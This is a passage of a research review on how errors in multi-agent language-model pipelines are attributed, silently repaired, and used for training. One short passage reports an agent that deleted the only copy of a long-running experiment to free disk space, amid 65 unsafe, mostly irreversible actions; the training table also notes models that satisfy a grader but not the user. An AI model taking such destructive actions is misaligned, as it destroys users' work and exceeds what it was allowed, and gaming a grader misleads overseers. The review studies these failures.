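Several of the top scores belong to a 9-billion-parameter model that Su and colleagues trained together with its harness. Finding the step with the first mistake remains hard when the errors occurred naturally. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six frontier models on long, human-labeled runs, and the best identified the first mistake in 27% of coding runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A small model trained on such labels did better than all six.

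The higher step scores on Who&When Pro should be read with caution because, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found, inserted errors leave traces in the text. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation picked the faulty one in 95% to 100% of runs. In one system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on the inserted-error labels scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Judges without this training lost at most nine points, so the problem mainly affects models trained on inserted errors.

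Benchmarks also differ on whom to blame when a reviewer is present. Suppose the reviewer had accepted "30%" as the answer to the coat question. Under the rule in Who&When, the solver is responsible, because its answer is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. Chen, Wang and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the run was recoverable until the reviewer accepted the answer. Their rule helps improve the reviewer, but it removes the solver's mistake from the count even when the run fails.

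Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the earliest fault behind each failure. In 37 of 88 runs from Who&When, they placed it before the step that human annotators had labeled decisive. They used a language model for their own annotation, so the exact count is uncertain. In 72% of all the failed runs they studied, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and agents usually did nothing about it.

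### What failed runs leave out

The standard definition of a decisive error requires a failed run, so a repaired mistake can never count as one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a run may contain several mistakes and that not all of them lead to failure. The Who&When Pro benchmark excludes repaired errors more directly. Its creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those that made the run fail, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark.

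In the earlier example of a system with a good reviewer, 380 of the solver's 400 wrong answers per 1,000 end in success. Even a perfect attribution method, if applied only to the failed runs, would find just the other 20, or 5% of the solver's mistakes.

Those 20 would also be unrepresentative. In the earlier case, the reviewer fixes every arithmetic slip but only half of the misread questions, so every failure is a misread question. A team that studied only failures would conclude that the solver often misreads questions and never makes arithmetic slips, although slips are nine in ten of its mistakes.

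Huang and colleagues used a judge that marked at least one local error in 54% of 258 successful runs and 75% of 1,570 failed ones. Of the 225 errors in successful runs, the agent that made the mistake corrected or worked around 57, an orchestrator redirected the run after 36, and another agent repaired 4. A further 51 were not repaired but did not prevent success, and the rest were trivial or had no clear effect. Repair by a different agent was therefore fairly rare in these systems, few of which had a dedicated reviewer. These figures count only errors the judge flagged, and there is no reliable estimate of its recall to correct for those it missed.

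Other studies of successful runs may leave out repaired errors by definition. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* reports errors in 36.9% of successful research runs, but a mistake the agent made and then recovered from does not by itself count as an error. That definition is sensible for judging whether the final answer is trustworthy, but it makes the figure unsuitable as an upstream error rate.

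Some mistakes in successful runs also cause harm that a correct answer doesn't undo. One agent in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and completed its task. An audit of all the runs, solved and unsolved, found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so finding them all required reading the full record of each run.

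## Why repaired errors persist and become hard to remove

Even when good records show a developer which upstream mistakes to fix, fixing them can make the whole system worse, because later parts may have come to rely on those mistakes.

Suppose an upstream model reads prices from invoices and always leaves out the 20% sales tax. An engineer adds a step that multiplies every price by 1.2, which makes the final results correct. Then a new version of the model starts to include the tax, and all the final results are 20% too high. The added step would always have spoiled a correct price, so its damage rate d was 100% from the start, but nobody could measure d while the model produced no correct prices.

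A reviewer that reads each answer is less rigid, but its developers may have written its instructions or chosen its training examples with the current upstream model's errors in mind. Take the earlier solver that errs 40% of the time, with a reviewer that fixes 95% of the errors and spoils nothing, for a final accuracy of 98%. An upgrade cuts the solver's error rate to 10%. The effect on the system depends on what happens to r and d (these figures are illustrative):

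| After the upgrade | r | d | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver stops making 30 of the 38 errors per 100 that the reviewer used to fix | 80% | 0% | 98% |
| The solver also makes new errors that the reviewer misses | 60% | 0% | 96% |
| The reviewer also spoils some right answers | 60% | 5% | 91.5% |

In the first row, the repair rate falls because the remaining errors are harder, not because the reviewer is worse. The other two rows show real losses. Damage also matters more when the upstream model is stronger, as in the earlier comparison of reviewers. Here, even if r stayed at 95%, a damage rate of 1.7% would cancel the benefit. A perfect safety filter avoids this problem because its damage rate is zero for any learner.

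### Correction cascades

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described this kind of dependence well before language-model pipelines. It draws on experience at Google to list ways in which machine-learning systems become expensive to maintain. One is the *correction cascade*. A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to learn a small correction to the first one's output. Later it may train a third model to correct the second.

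Each correction fits the errors of the model beneath it, which can create an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate makes the system worse. Sculley and colleagues suggest either teaching the original model to handle both problems, with extra input features that distinguish them, or building a separate model. They also describe a simpler case, in which a model learns from a badly calibrated input signal whose owners later correct it without telling anyone. The paper's argument rests on experience, and it does not measure how often either situation occurs.

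*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested what happens when someone repairs one component of a system and leaves the others alone. The system captioned images in three steps. A detector listed words for what it detected in the image, a language model turned the words into candidate captions without access to the image, and a reranker picked the best one. Paid online workers corrected the output of one component at a time, and the rest of the system then ran on the corrected output.

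For an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When workers removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. The researchers call this *non-monotonic error*. Each component had been trained separately, so a fix can do harm even when no later component has adapted to the fault. Such cases were exceptions. Across 1,000 images, fixing the detector produced a gain of 18%, fixing the language model 3% and fixing the reranker 27%.

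### The module to blame and the module to patch

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, looked for the same effect in a language-model agent. The agent handles customer requests from the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to cancel orders, exchange goods and so on. Four modules run in order, each a separate model call:

1. A query rewriter restates the customer's request.
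2. A planner identifies what the customer wants.
3. A router chooses a tool and its arguments.
4. A response generator writes the reply.

The study covers only the agent's first action on each task. A judge model compares each module's output with a reference output from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gives it a severity between 0 and 0.99. The failure score for the run is

F = −Σ log(1 − severity_i),

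so a lower score is better. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, F averaged 1.87 when the agent chose the right first tool and 4.69 when it did not.

To find which module contributed most to F, the researchers replaced one module's output at a time with the reference output, reran the later modules and measured how far F fell. Over 500 tasks with GPT-4o mini, the average fall was 1.02 for the router, 0.82 for the planner, 0.59 for the response generator and 0.36 for the query rewriter. The router also produced the largest fall with the other two agents, Qwen3-32b and Llama 4 Scout.

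The researchers then tried to improve one module at a time by adding five correction examples to its prompt, each with an input, the module's wrong output and the reference output. They took the examples from the 500 diagnosis tasks and tested the patched agents on separate tasks.

| | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-32b | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 111 | 49 | 111 |
| F without a patch | 3.69 | 3.53 | 3.60 |
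| Change in F, router patched | +0.24 | +0.68 | −0.01 |
| Change in F, query rewriter patched | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.40 |
| Right first tool, no patch | 37.8% | 44.9% | 42.3% |
| Right first tool, router patched | 33.3% | 24.5% | not given |
| Right first tool, query rewriter patched | 44.1% | 44.9% | 53.2% |
| Router's compensation rate | 98.2% | 96.0% | 0% |

Patching the router, the module most to blame, made two of the three agents worse and had no effect on the third. All three scored better with the query rewriter patched than with the router patched. That difference is statistically clear for GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32b but could be due to chance for Llama 4 Scout. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the improvement from patching the query rewriter over no patch could be due to chance for every agent.

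Yoon and Kim explain the pattern with a hypothesis they call the Linguistic Contract, in which each module adapts to the usual output of the one before it, including its errors, so correcting the router disrupts the response generator. They cite the last row of the table as support, where the router patch harmed the two agents with high compensation rates but not the agent with a rate of zero.

### How far the evidence supports the hypothesis

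The compensation rate of 98.2% shows that the router did better with better input on almost every task, but not that it had been repairing bad input. The researchers gave the router clean inputs from the reference model and compared two versions of the run, one in which the router ran again on those inputs and one in which it kept its original output. They counted a task as compensation if running the router again lowered F by more than 0.05. But a router that had fully repaired its faulty input would have produced a good output both times, so the difference would have been close to zero.

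The opposite outcome would be better evidence that later modules rely on faults. In that outcome, a module's fresh output from clean input makes the run worse. With GPT-4o mini, this happened on 40 of the 500 tasks for the planner, two for the router and none for the response generator. One of the planner cases looks like silent repair. A customer asked to cancel one order and change the address on another, the planner labelled the request a modification, and the router chose the cancellation tool anyway.

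Part of the harm also arose inside the router. With the patch, the number of tasks on which the router chose the right first tool fell from 42 to 37 with GPT-4o mini and from 22 to 12 with Qwen3-32b. The response generator runs after that choice, so it cannot have caused the drop. The five examples may have misled the router. The examples given to Qwen3-32b were GPT-4o mini's mistakes and may not have resembled Qwen3-32b's own. The diagnosis tasks also differed from the test tasks. GPT-4o mini chose the right first tool on 97.6% of the diagnosis tasks and 37.8% of the test tasks.

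Other attempts to repair the router, by having GPT-5 rewrite its instructions or by replacing its model with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, had almost no effect. If the response generator depended closely on the old router's errors, a different router model should have caused trouble too, unless it made much the same errors. Replacing the router's output with the reference output lowered F by 2.01 for GPT-4o mini and 1.80 for Llama 4 Scout. Some of that drop is automatic, because F includes the router's own severity, but a correct router output evidently did not ruin the rest of the run.

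Yoon and Kim acknowledge several of these limits. The compensation rate comes from the same kind of measurement as the diagnosis, so it is not independent evidence of adaptation. They tested patches on only one pipeline in one domain, and the comparison across agents has only three data points. All the patches changed prompts, and no module was trained on another's output, so the experiment gives little evidence of how strongly a trained reviewer would depend on its upstream model.

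The practical finding is better supported than the explanation. The module that causes the most failures may not be the best one to patch, and a developer has to run the whole system to find out. *ADOPT* (2025), a method for optimising all of a pipeline's prompts together, starts from the similar observation that prompts which work well separately can work poorly together, because upstream steps often have no information about which parts of their output later steps use.

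### Compensation inside a network

A related effect occurs within a single model. Researchers often estimate how important a part of a neural network is by disabling it and measuring how much performance drops. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that later layers changed their behaviour in response. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred next word had lost. The disabled layer therefore looked much less important than it was in the intact network.

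The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, so it had not learned to compensate by practicing with parts missing. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation in several model families when they disabled single attention heads, which are smaller units within a layer. The compensation was incomplete and varied widely from one text to the next. Sometimes the later parts overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

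If two reviewers in a pipeline catch mostly the same errors, removing either one in a test barely changes the final score, and a developer might conclude that neither is needed.

### Software that tolerates malformed messages

Network engineers have decades of experience with faults that survive because other programs accept them. The robustness principle, an old rule of Internet design, is to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". It helped early programs work together while specifications were still incomplete. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) that applying it too broadly does harm over time.

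When a receiving program silently accepts a faulty message, the sender's developers have no reason to fix the fault. Other programs start sending similar messages, and every new receiver then has to accept them too. Eventually the fault becomes part of the standard in practice, and new programs must be "bug-for-bug compatible" with existing ones.

One example comes from TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. A client opens a connection with a message that may contain optional extensions in any order. Some widely used servers cut the connection if the last extension was empty. The specification allowed such messages, so the servers were at fault, but client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug. Once every client did so, the servers worked normally and their owners had little reason to fix them.

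Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable situations. If most programs reject faulty messages, a new program that sends them fails at once, and its developers fix it. If most programs accept them, a new program has to accept them as well. A strict program that returns a clear error to whoever made the mistake therefore provides feedback that a lenient one does not. Thomson and Schinazi credit the error messages in QUIC, a newer Internet protocol, with helping developers improve their software.

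They acknowledge that their advice has limits. It works only if someone can update the faulty software, and some devices never receive updates. Temporary tolerance may then be necessary, ideally with a written plan for removing it. Flexibility can also be right where people write the input by hand, as with web pages. The Internet Architecture Board, the committee that published the document, approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that the advice applies in every situation.

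### Nurses who work around failures

Hospitals are a human example of workers fixing failures well while the organisation learns little from them. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The observers recorded 194 failures, or six to seven per eight-hour shift. Of these, 166 were problems, such as missing supplies, medicines or information, and 28 were errors, meaning tasks done wrongly or unnecessarily.

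For 93% of the problems, nurses did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and told nobody who could prevent a recurrence. The researchers found a step towards prevention in only 7% of cases, even though they counted any attempt to call attention to a problem. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit. This gave the patients clean beds but left the other unit with less linen, and the supply department had no sign of the shortage.

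These nurses were skilled and committed, and most of the hospitals were known for excellent nursing. They were also busy, and coping with failures took an average of 33 minutes per shift, which left less time to deal with causes. Of the nurses interviewed, 70% believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions on their own, and most of those asked found working around an obstacle satisfying. Tucker and Edmondson call the result an illusory balance, because each fix appears to solve the problem while the same failures return and the nurses gradually burn out.

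The study's sample was not representative, and one small community hospital accounted for 34% of the observation time. The study shows how rarely nurses reported problems, but not how many failures reporting would have prevented. In *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing*, Tucker and Spear (2006) followed up with minute-by-minute records of 11 nurses at six hospitals to measure how such failures affect productivity.

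### What carries over to trained models

In both cases, a local fix keeps the service running and removes the pressure to correct the source of the error. A trainer that receives only final scores is in much the same position as the linen supplier, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the upstream model is working well.

Nurses keep quiet about the problems they fix because they lack time, worry about their reputation and take pride in coping. These reasons don't apply to a reviewing model, and a developer can have the system log every change automatically.

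Model pipelines can also differ from TLS in who controls the components. Thousands of organisations run TLS servers, and no one can update them all at once. A company that controls both its solver and its reviewer can change them together, so its faults need not become permanent. A developer who rents the upstream model from another company is closer to the TLS case, because they may only be able to fix faults downstream.

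When a strict receiver rejects a message, a programmer can read the error and change the code, but rejecting a model's output does not change the model's weights unless the rejection is used in training.

Developers can make a downstream model dependent on upstream errors when they train it, write its prompt, choose its examples or add code around it. The dependence can become strong when both models train together, as when the generator described earlier came to rely on its retry after training with the evaluator. Once a model is deployed with fixed weights, use alone does not make it more dependent.

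Dependence is not inevitable, however. The Verifier and Corrector in MarsRL also improved the answers of a Solver they had never trained with. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that small models trained only on clean number sequences could often correctly continue sequences with some numbers deleted or replaced. After further training on moderately damaged sequences, the model was still right half the time with 90% of positions damaged, up from 40%, and had no measurable loss on clean sequences. A model can therefore learn to tolerate faults without needing them. But these were small models on a simple task, and none of the studies here trained a reviewer on one model's errors and then replaced that model with a better version.

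### Testing the repairer after an upstream change

Whenever the upstream model changes, its developers should test the repairer again, because the old values of r and d describe the repairer paired with the previous version. Changes to the upstream prompt or tools also count, as do updates by an outside provider.

The comparison should include more than the old and new systems. For the upgraded solver in the worst case above, with illustrative rates for a retrained reviewer, the figures are:

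| System | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old solver, old reviewer | 98% |
| New solver, old reviewer | 91.5% |
| New solver, no reviewer | 90% |
| New solver, retrained reviewer (r = 90%, d = 0) | 99% |

A team that looked only at the first two rows would reject a much better solver. This is the improvement deadlock that Sculley and colleagues describe. Nushi and colleagues recommend testing fixes in combination because two closely linked components may improve the result only when both change.

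Developers can check for new damage with a fairly small sample. If the reviewer leaves all of 180 right answers intact, they can be 95% confident that d is below 1.7%, the level that would cancel the upgrade's benefit if r stayed at 95%. A solver that is right 90% of the time produces about 180 right answers in 200 attempts but only about 20 wrong ones, so measuring r takes a much larger sample.

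Sometimes the best change is to remove a repairer. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) observes that the software around a model, called the harness, contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve. Anthropic gives examples in a separate account of building applications with a generator and an evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as its context filled up, so the harness periodically cleared the context and started a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so the developer dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks that the generator handled reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones.

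The developer first removed many parts at once, lost performance and could not tell which parts had mattered, then switched to removing one at a time. Single removals are easier to interpret but can miss parts that compensate for each other's absence, so some removals are worth testing in pairs. The savings can be large. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

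If the repairer is still needed but performs worse, its developers can retrain it on the new upstream model's outputs. The training set should include many correct answers so that the repairer learns when to leave an answer alone. Errors will be harder to collect than before, because an upstream model that errs 10% of the time must produce about 10,000 answers to yield 1,000 errors. The team can keep the old upstream version in service until the new pair passes its tests, as Sculley and colleagues advise for any input signal that may change.

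## Whether to train the upstream model on its repaired errors

A developer with good records of repaired errors can show them to engineers, count them in evaluations, or train the upstream model on them. Training is the riskiest use because wrong verdicts can make the model worse. Engineers can dismiss a verdict that looks wrong, and evaluators can correct for a known rate of false flags.

Better measurement can expose silent repair before anyone changes the model. GitHub originally tuned Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also considers how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. If a developer accepts a suggestion and then rewrites half of it, the suggestion still counts as accepted, but fewer of its characters remain.

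### What training could gain

The main benefit of training the upstream model on its repaired errors is less dependence on the repairer. In the running example, if training cut the solver's error rate from 40% to 10% and the reviewer's rates stayed the same, final accuracy would rise only from 98% to 99.5%, but accuracy without the reviewer would rise from 60% to 90%.

A better solver can also reduce the system's token use, mostly by letting it skip reviews rather than by reducing the number of repairs. In Tanveer's experiment, the upstream model used 668 tokens per problem on its own, while the system used 2,207 with self-review and 3,511 with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer. Even with Llama-3.1-8B as the reviewer, which rejected only two answers out of 100, the system used 1,353 tokens per problem.

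Repairs also produce corrected examples as a by-product of normal work. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud with more than 10,000 daily users, who each send an average of 273 requests a day. That gives about 2.7 million chances a day to see what a programmer wanted, without paying anyone to label data.

When every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the model learns nothing from the rewards, but it can still learn from a corrected answer. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests using corrections early in training, when successes are rare, and rewards later.

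### Reasons to leave the errors alone

If the repairer is permanent, the upstream model may not need to improve. A learner trained behind a perfect, permanent safety filter can perform as well as any safe policy even if it keeps proposing unsafe actions. Correcting the upstream model late can also do harm, because downstream components may have come to rely on its errors.

Consent is a separate problem, because a doctor who corrects a draft note is completing a patient's record and may not know that a company wants to train on the correction. Dong and colleagues write that using live sessions requires rigorous de-identification and anonymisation to protect users' privacy and their employers' code. Removing names reduces the privacy risk but doesn't give the company permission to use the text. A company can count repairs without keeping any text, but it needs the text to train on corrections.

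The repairer may also be wrong, and the seriousness of this depends on how training uses its verdicts.

### How good an objection is as a label

The table uses Tanveer's results to show the training data that self-review's 59 objections and gpt-oss-20b's 28 would produce if nobody checked them.

| Use of the objections | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise every objection: penalties that hit a right answer | 18 of 59 (31%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
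| Fine-tune on the answer after the objection: right targets | 24 of 59 (41%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Prefer each changed answer to the original: right over wrong | 9 of 35 (26%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Same pairs: both answers wrong | 23 of 35 | 12 of 24 |
| Same pairs: wrong over right | 3 of 35 | 0 of 24 |

Objections from gpt-oss-20b are reliable evidence that an answer is wrong, since 27 of the 28 were justified. They are much less useful for finding the right answer, because more than half of the final answers after an objection were still wrong. A developer could therefore trust a reviewer's verdicts without training on its corrections.

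Checking the corrections against reference answers would leave 9 new right answers from self-review and 12 from gpt-oss-20b. The other right answers in the second row were already right before the objection. Each new right answer took about 25,000 tokens with self-review and 29,000 with gpt-oss-20b, counting all the tokens used on the 100 problems. The upstream model could have made roughly 40 fresh attempts at a problem with the same number of tokens.

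A developer who can check corrections this way can also grade the original answers directly, so verified corrections are worth the effort mainly on problems that the upstream model almost never solves by itself.

### Four ways to train on a repaired error

In the table below, x is the prompt, y is the original output and y′ is the correction. F is the first-pass score and R is the reward for the final result. π is the probability the model in training assigns to an output given x, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function h(y) = log π(y) − log π₀(y) measures how much more likely an output has become.

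| Method | Reward or loss | Data needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass reward | reward = F | A grade for the original | The model satisfies the grader but not the user, or improves at the system's expense |
| Penalty per repair | reward = R − c if repaired, otherwise R | A record that a repair took place | Right answers receive penalties for false objections |
| Preference pair | loss = −log σ(β · [h(y′) − h(y)]) | The original and the correction | Both outputs are poor, or both become less likely |
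| Fine-tuning on the correction | loss = −log π(y′) | The prompt and the correction | The model imitates errors, or facts it could not have known |

Rewarding the upstream model for its first-pass output is the most direct option when a test or reference answer can grade that output. If the grade comes from users' behaviour instead, it also reflects how the product presents the output. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) notes that users may dismiss a correct edit because they don't want it at that moment. When the developers stopped repeating suggestions that users had ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, although the model had not changed.

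**Penalty per repair.** The cost c makes a repaired success worth less than a clean one. If the trainer penalises every objection, the penalty widens the expected gap between right and wrong answers by

c · (recall − false-flag rate).

This comes to 0.51c for self-review and 0.54c for gpt-oss-20b, so on average both penalties discourage errors. Self-review does so despite its 18 false objections because it flags wrong answers much more often than right ones.

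That average can hide a consistent mistake. If a reviewer always objects to a valid but unusual method, the penalty teaches the upstream model to avoid that method. Penalising the model only when an objection led to a changed answer would remove most of the false penalties, since only 3 of the 35 answers changed in self-review had been right before the change. But in this system the upstream model made the revisions itself, so it could avoid that penalty by ignoring criticism.

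A **preference pair** for the coat question would rank "28%" above "30%". The loss in the table comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for learning from such rankings. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to each pair.

The loss falls whenever the correction becomes more likely relative to the original, even if both become less likely. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If the correction, "28%", falls to half its former probability and the original, "30%", falls to a tenth, the loss drops to 0.18. The model is now more likely to answer "28%" than "30%", but it answers "28%" less often than before, and the lost probability has gone to other answers.

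**Fine-tuning on the correction** needs only the prompt and the corrected text, but the loss does not include the original mistake. GitHub ran into this limit when training a model to suggest a programmer's next edit. Fine-tuning showed the model good edits but could not explicitly teach it what made an edit bad, so GitHub added reinforcement learning with a grader.

### Training on only the corrected words

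Fine-tuning on a whole corrected response also teaches the model many incidental choices of wording. Yakovleva and colleagues avoid this by training on only the few words that fix the mistake. They train a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese but answer in English.

An editor, which can be a program or another language model, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. The model continues from the corrected text, and the editor intervenes again if necessary. The loss for each correction is

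−log π(y* | s),

where s is the prompt and all the text before the mistake, and y* is the replacement. The average replacement is shorter than two tokens. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour between corrections. Cursor's turn-level hints likewise aim the update at the faulty step.

The researchers trained the model Qwen3-32B and tested it on the kinds of instruction used in training, on new kinds, and on olympiad-level mathematics without such instructions.

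| Training | Practised instructions | New kinds of instruction | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning on whole corrected responses | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Corrected words only, fixed dataset | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrected words only, new data as the model changes | 97% | 34% | 59% |

Fine-tuning on whole responses used the same corrected responses as the fixed dataset, so the gain from 40% to 87% did not come from better examples. The penalty on drift may explain some of the gain. Collecting new corrections during training gave the best results on practised instructions but did worse than the fixed dataset on new kinds of instructions.

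These corrections were unusually dependable because a sentence's language is easy to check. A reviewer of a mathematical proof is much more likely to flag the wrong place or suggest a wrong replacement.

### Edits that reflect taste

People often change a model's output because they would have written it differently, even when it contains no error. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of edit in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, using an early framework, PRELUDE. GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a question-and-answer style for film reviews.

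After each substantial edit, the CIPHER method used a language model to write a short description of the preference that might explain the edit. For the next document, it retrieved the descriptions from similar earlier documents and added them to the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Over 200 rounds, this reduced the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that did not learn.

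Simpler versions, which inferred a single preference for all documents, led to more editing of summaries than no learning at all. Learning from an edit that suits one document can therefore make others worse, which is a risk for any trainer that treats every edit as a general correction.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) used similar tasks to compare ways of changing the model itself. The researchers collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from two simulated users. A thorough user applied every hidden preference, while a partial user applied only some of them each time. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of edits and measured how much the thorough user still changed its responses. The table shows the amount of editing relative to response length, so lower is better.

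| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on original and edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuning helped much less with partial edits, especially for summaries, because it teaches the model to reproduce the errors users left in. Misra and colleagues prove that the error remaining after fine-tuning depends on how likely users are to turn a response into the best possible one. DPO only needs each edit to improve the response, and it did better than fine-tuning with partial edits. But it failed on summaries with thorough edits, and models trained with it tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers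 cut off these repetitions before scoring.

Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries but not the best emails, so neither the kind of task nor the kind of edit alone determines which method works best. The paper also analyses reinforcement learning with the amount of editing as a penalty, but does not test it.

### Edits from programmers and translators

Dong and colleagues provide the largest test with real users. Their system records the code before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves on, it extracts whatever is now between those two pieces. A larger model trims this text to the part the programmer needed at the time, and another check removes invalid code, passwords and personal information. The upstream model, which has about 7 billion parameters, then learns to produce the result directly.

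The team trained on 50,000 such examples and improved the process over five months. Among Tencent Cloud's own developers, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, the acceptance rate was 25.0% for the model trained on conventional data and 37.6% for the new one. The share of all outside users' code that the model wrote rose less, from 36.1% to 40.6%.

These gains do not measure the value of corrections alone, because the examples also include code that programmers accepted unchanged or wrote without help. Programmers may also accept a suggestion that is wrong. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick workaround, and that this problem will matter more as the model improves.

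Cursor also improved Composer by training it with rewards based on users' reactions. In a controlled comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

Old corrections can become misleading when developers upgrade the upstream model. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in translation at Amazon. Human editors had corrected the output of an older system, but a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, already produced translations that were better than the corrected ones in most respects. The corrected translations were still better in a few ways, such as following the company's style guide.

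The researchers trained the new model on about 24,000 corrected English-to-Hindi translations. They measured the share of 5,000 test passages that passed seven quality checks by another language model. Fine-tuning on the corrections raised this share by 1.8 percentage points, but DPO made no clear difference (−0.4 points).

The paper's own method, StalePO, makes both the old uncorrected text and its correction less likely, with more pressure on the uncorrected one, so that the model learns the difference without copying either. It also penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less likely, and limits changes in its choice of each next word. StalePO raised the share by 14.9 points. None of its three parts produced a clear gain alone, but the first two together raised the share by 7.4 points.

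Professional translators found a similar improvement of 13.8 points on a smaller set. Most of the gain was in style and fluency, but the share of passages that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points in the automatic evaluation and 3.5 points in the human one. For English to Turkish, where the researchers used all corrections without selecting for style, the overall gain was 4.6 points.

### Corrections the model could not have known

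A repairer sometimes has information that the upstream model lacks. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines 30,000 de-identified medical visits in which a clinician had edited a model's draft of part of the clinical note. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained information that was not in the model's input. The clinician might have added a test result, or something the patient said outside the recording.

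Training on such an edit teaches the model to write a test result it has never seen. To measure the effect, Jeong and colleagues built a dataset from 5,821 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a research database of medical records. Three small models drafted summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match the content and style of the clinicians' summaries.

Fine-tuning on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patient records. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the overlap in medical terms with the clinicians' summaries rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B lost nearly a full point of accuracy, and Gemma-3-4B, which started lower, lost 0.18.

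The researchers then undid the edits that the patient records did not support and trained again. This kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. For eight stays, they judged the untrained model more faithful to the records than the model trained on all edits. For nine, they judged the model trained without the unsupported edits at least as faithful as the untrained one.

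Separating edits that reflected personal taste from generally useful ones was harder. The automatic classifier agreed with the experts on 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. For Qwen and Llama, removing the edits classified as personal made the summaries more faithful to the records but reduced the improvement in content, so some of those edits were probably useful to everyone.

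The same problem can occur when an automated reviewer uses a search engine or a customer database. If the solver cannot see the database, its answer may be the best possible from its input, and penalizing the solver would be unfair. An engineer who sees many such repairs can give the solver access to the missing information. Training on the corrections cannot replace that access.

### Keeping some checks out of training

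A check's verdicts become less informative about a model that has trained on them. Suppose a solver gets 20% of its answers wrong and a reviewer flags three-quarters of those errors. If training removes every error the reviewer can detect, the error rate falls to 5%, but the reviewer flags none of the remaining errors. Its recall has dropped from 75% to zero although the reviewer is the same, and its approval is now much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

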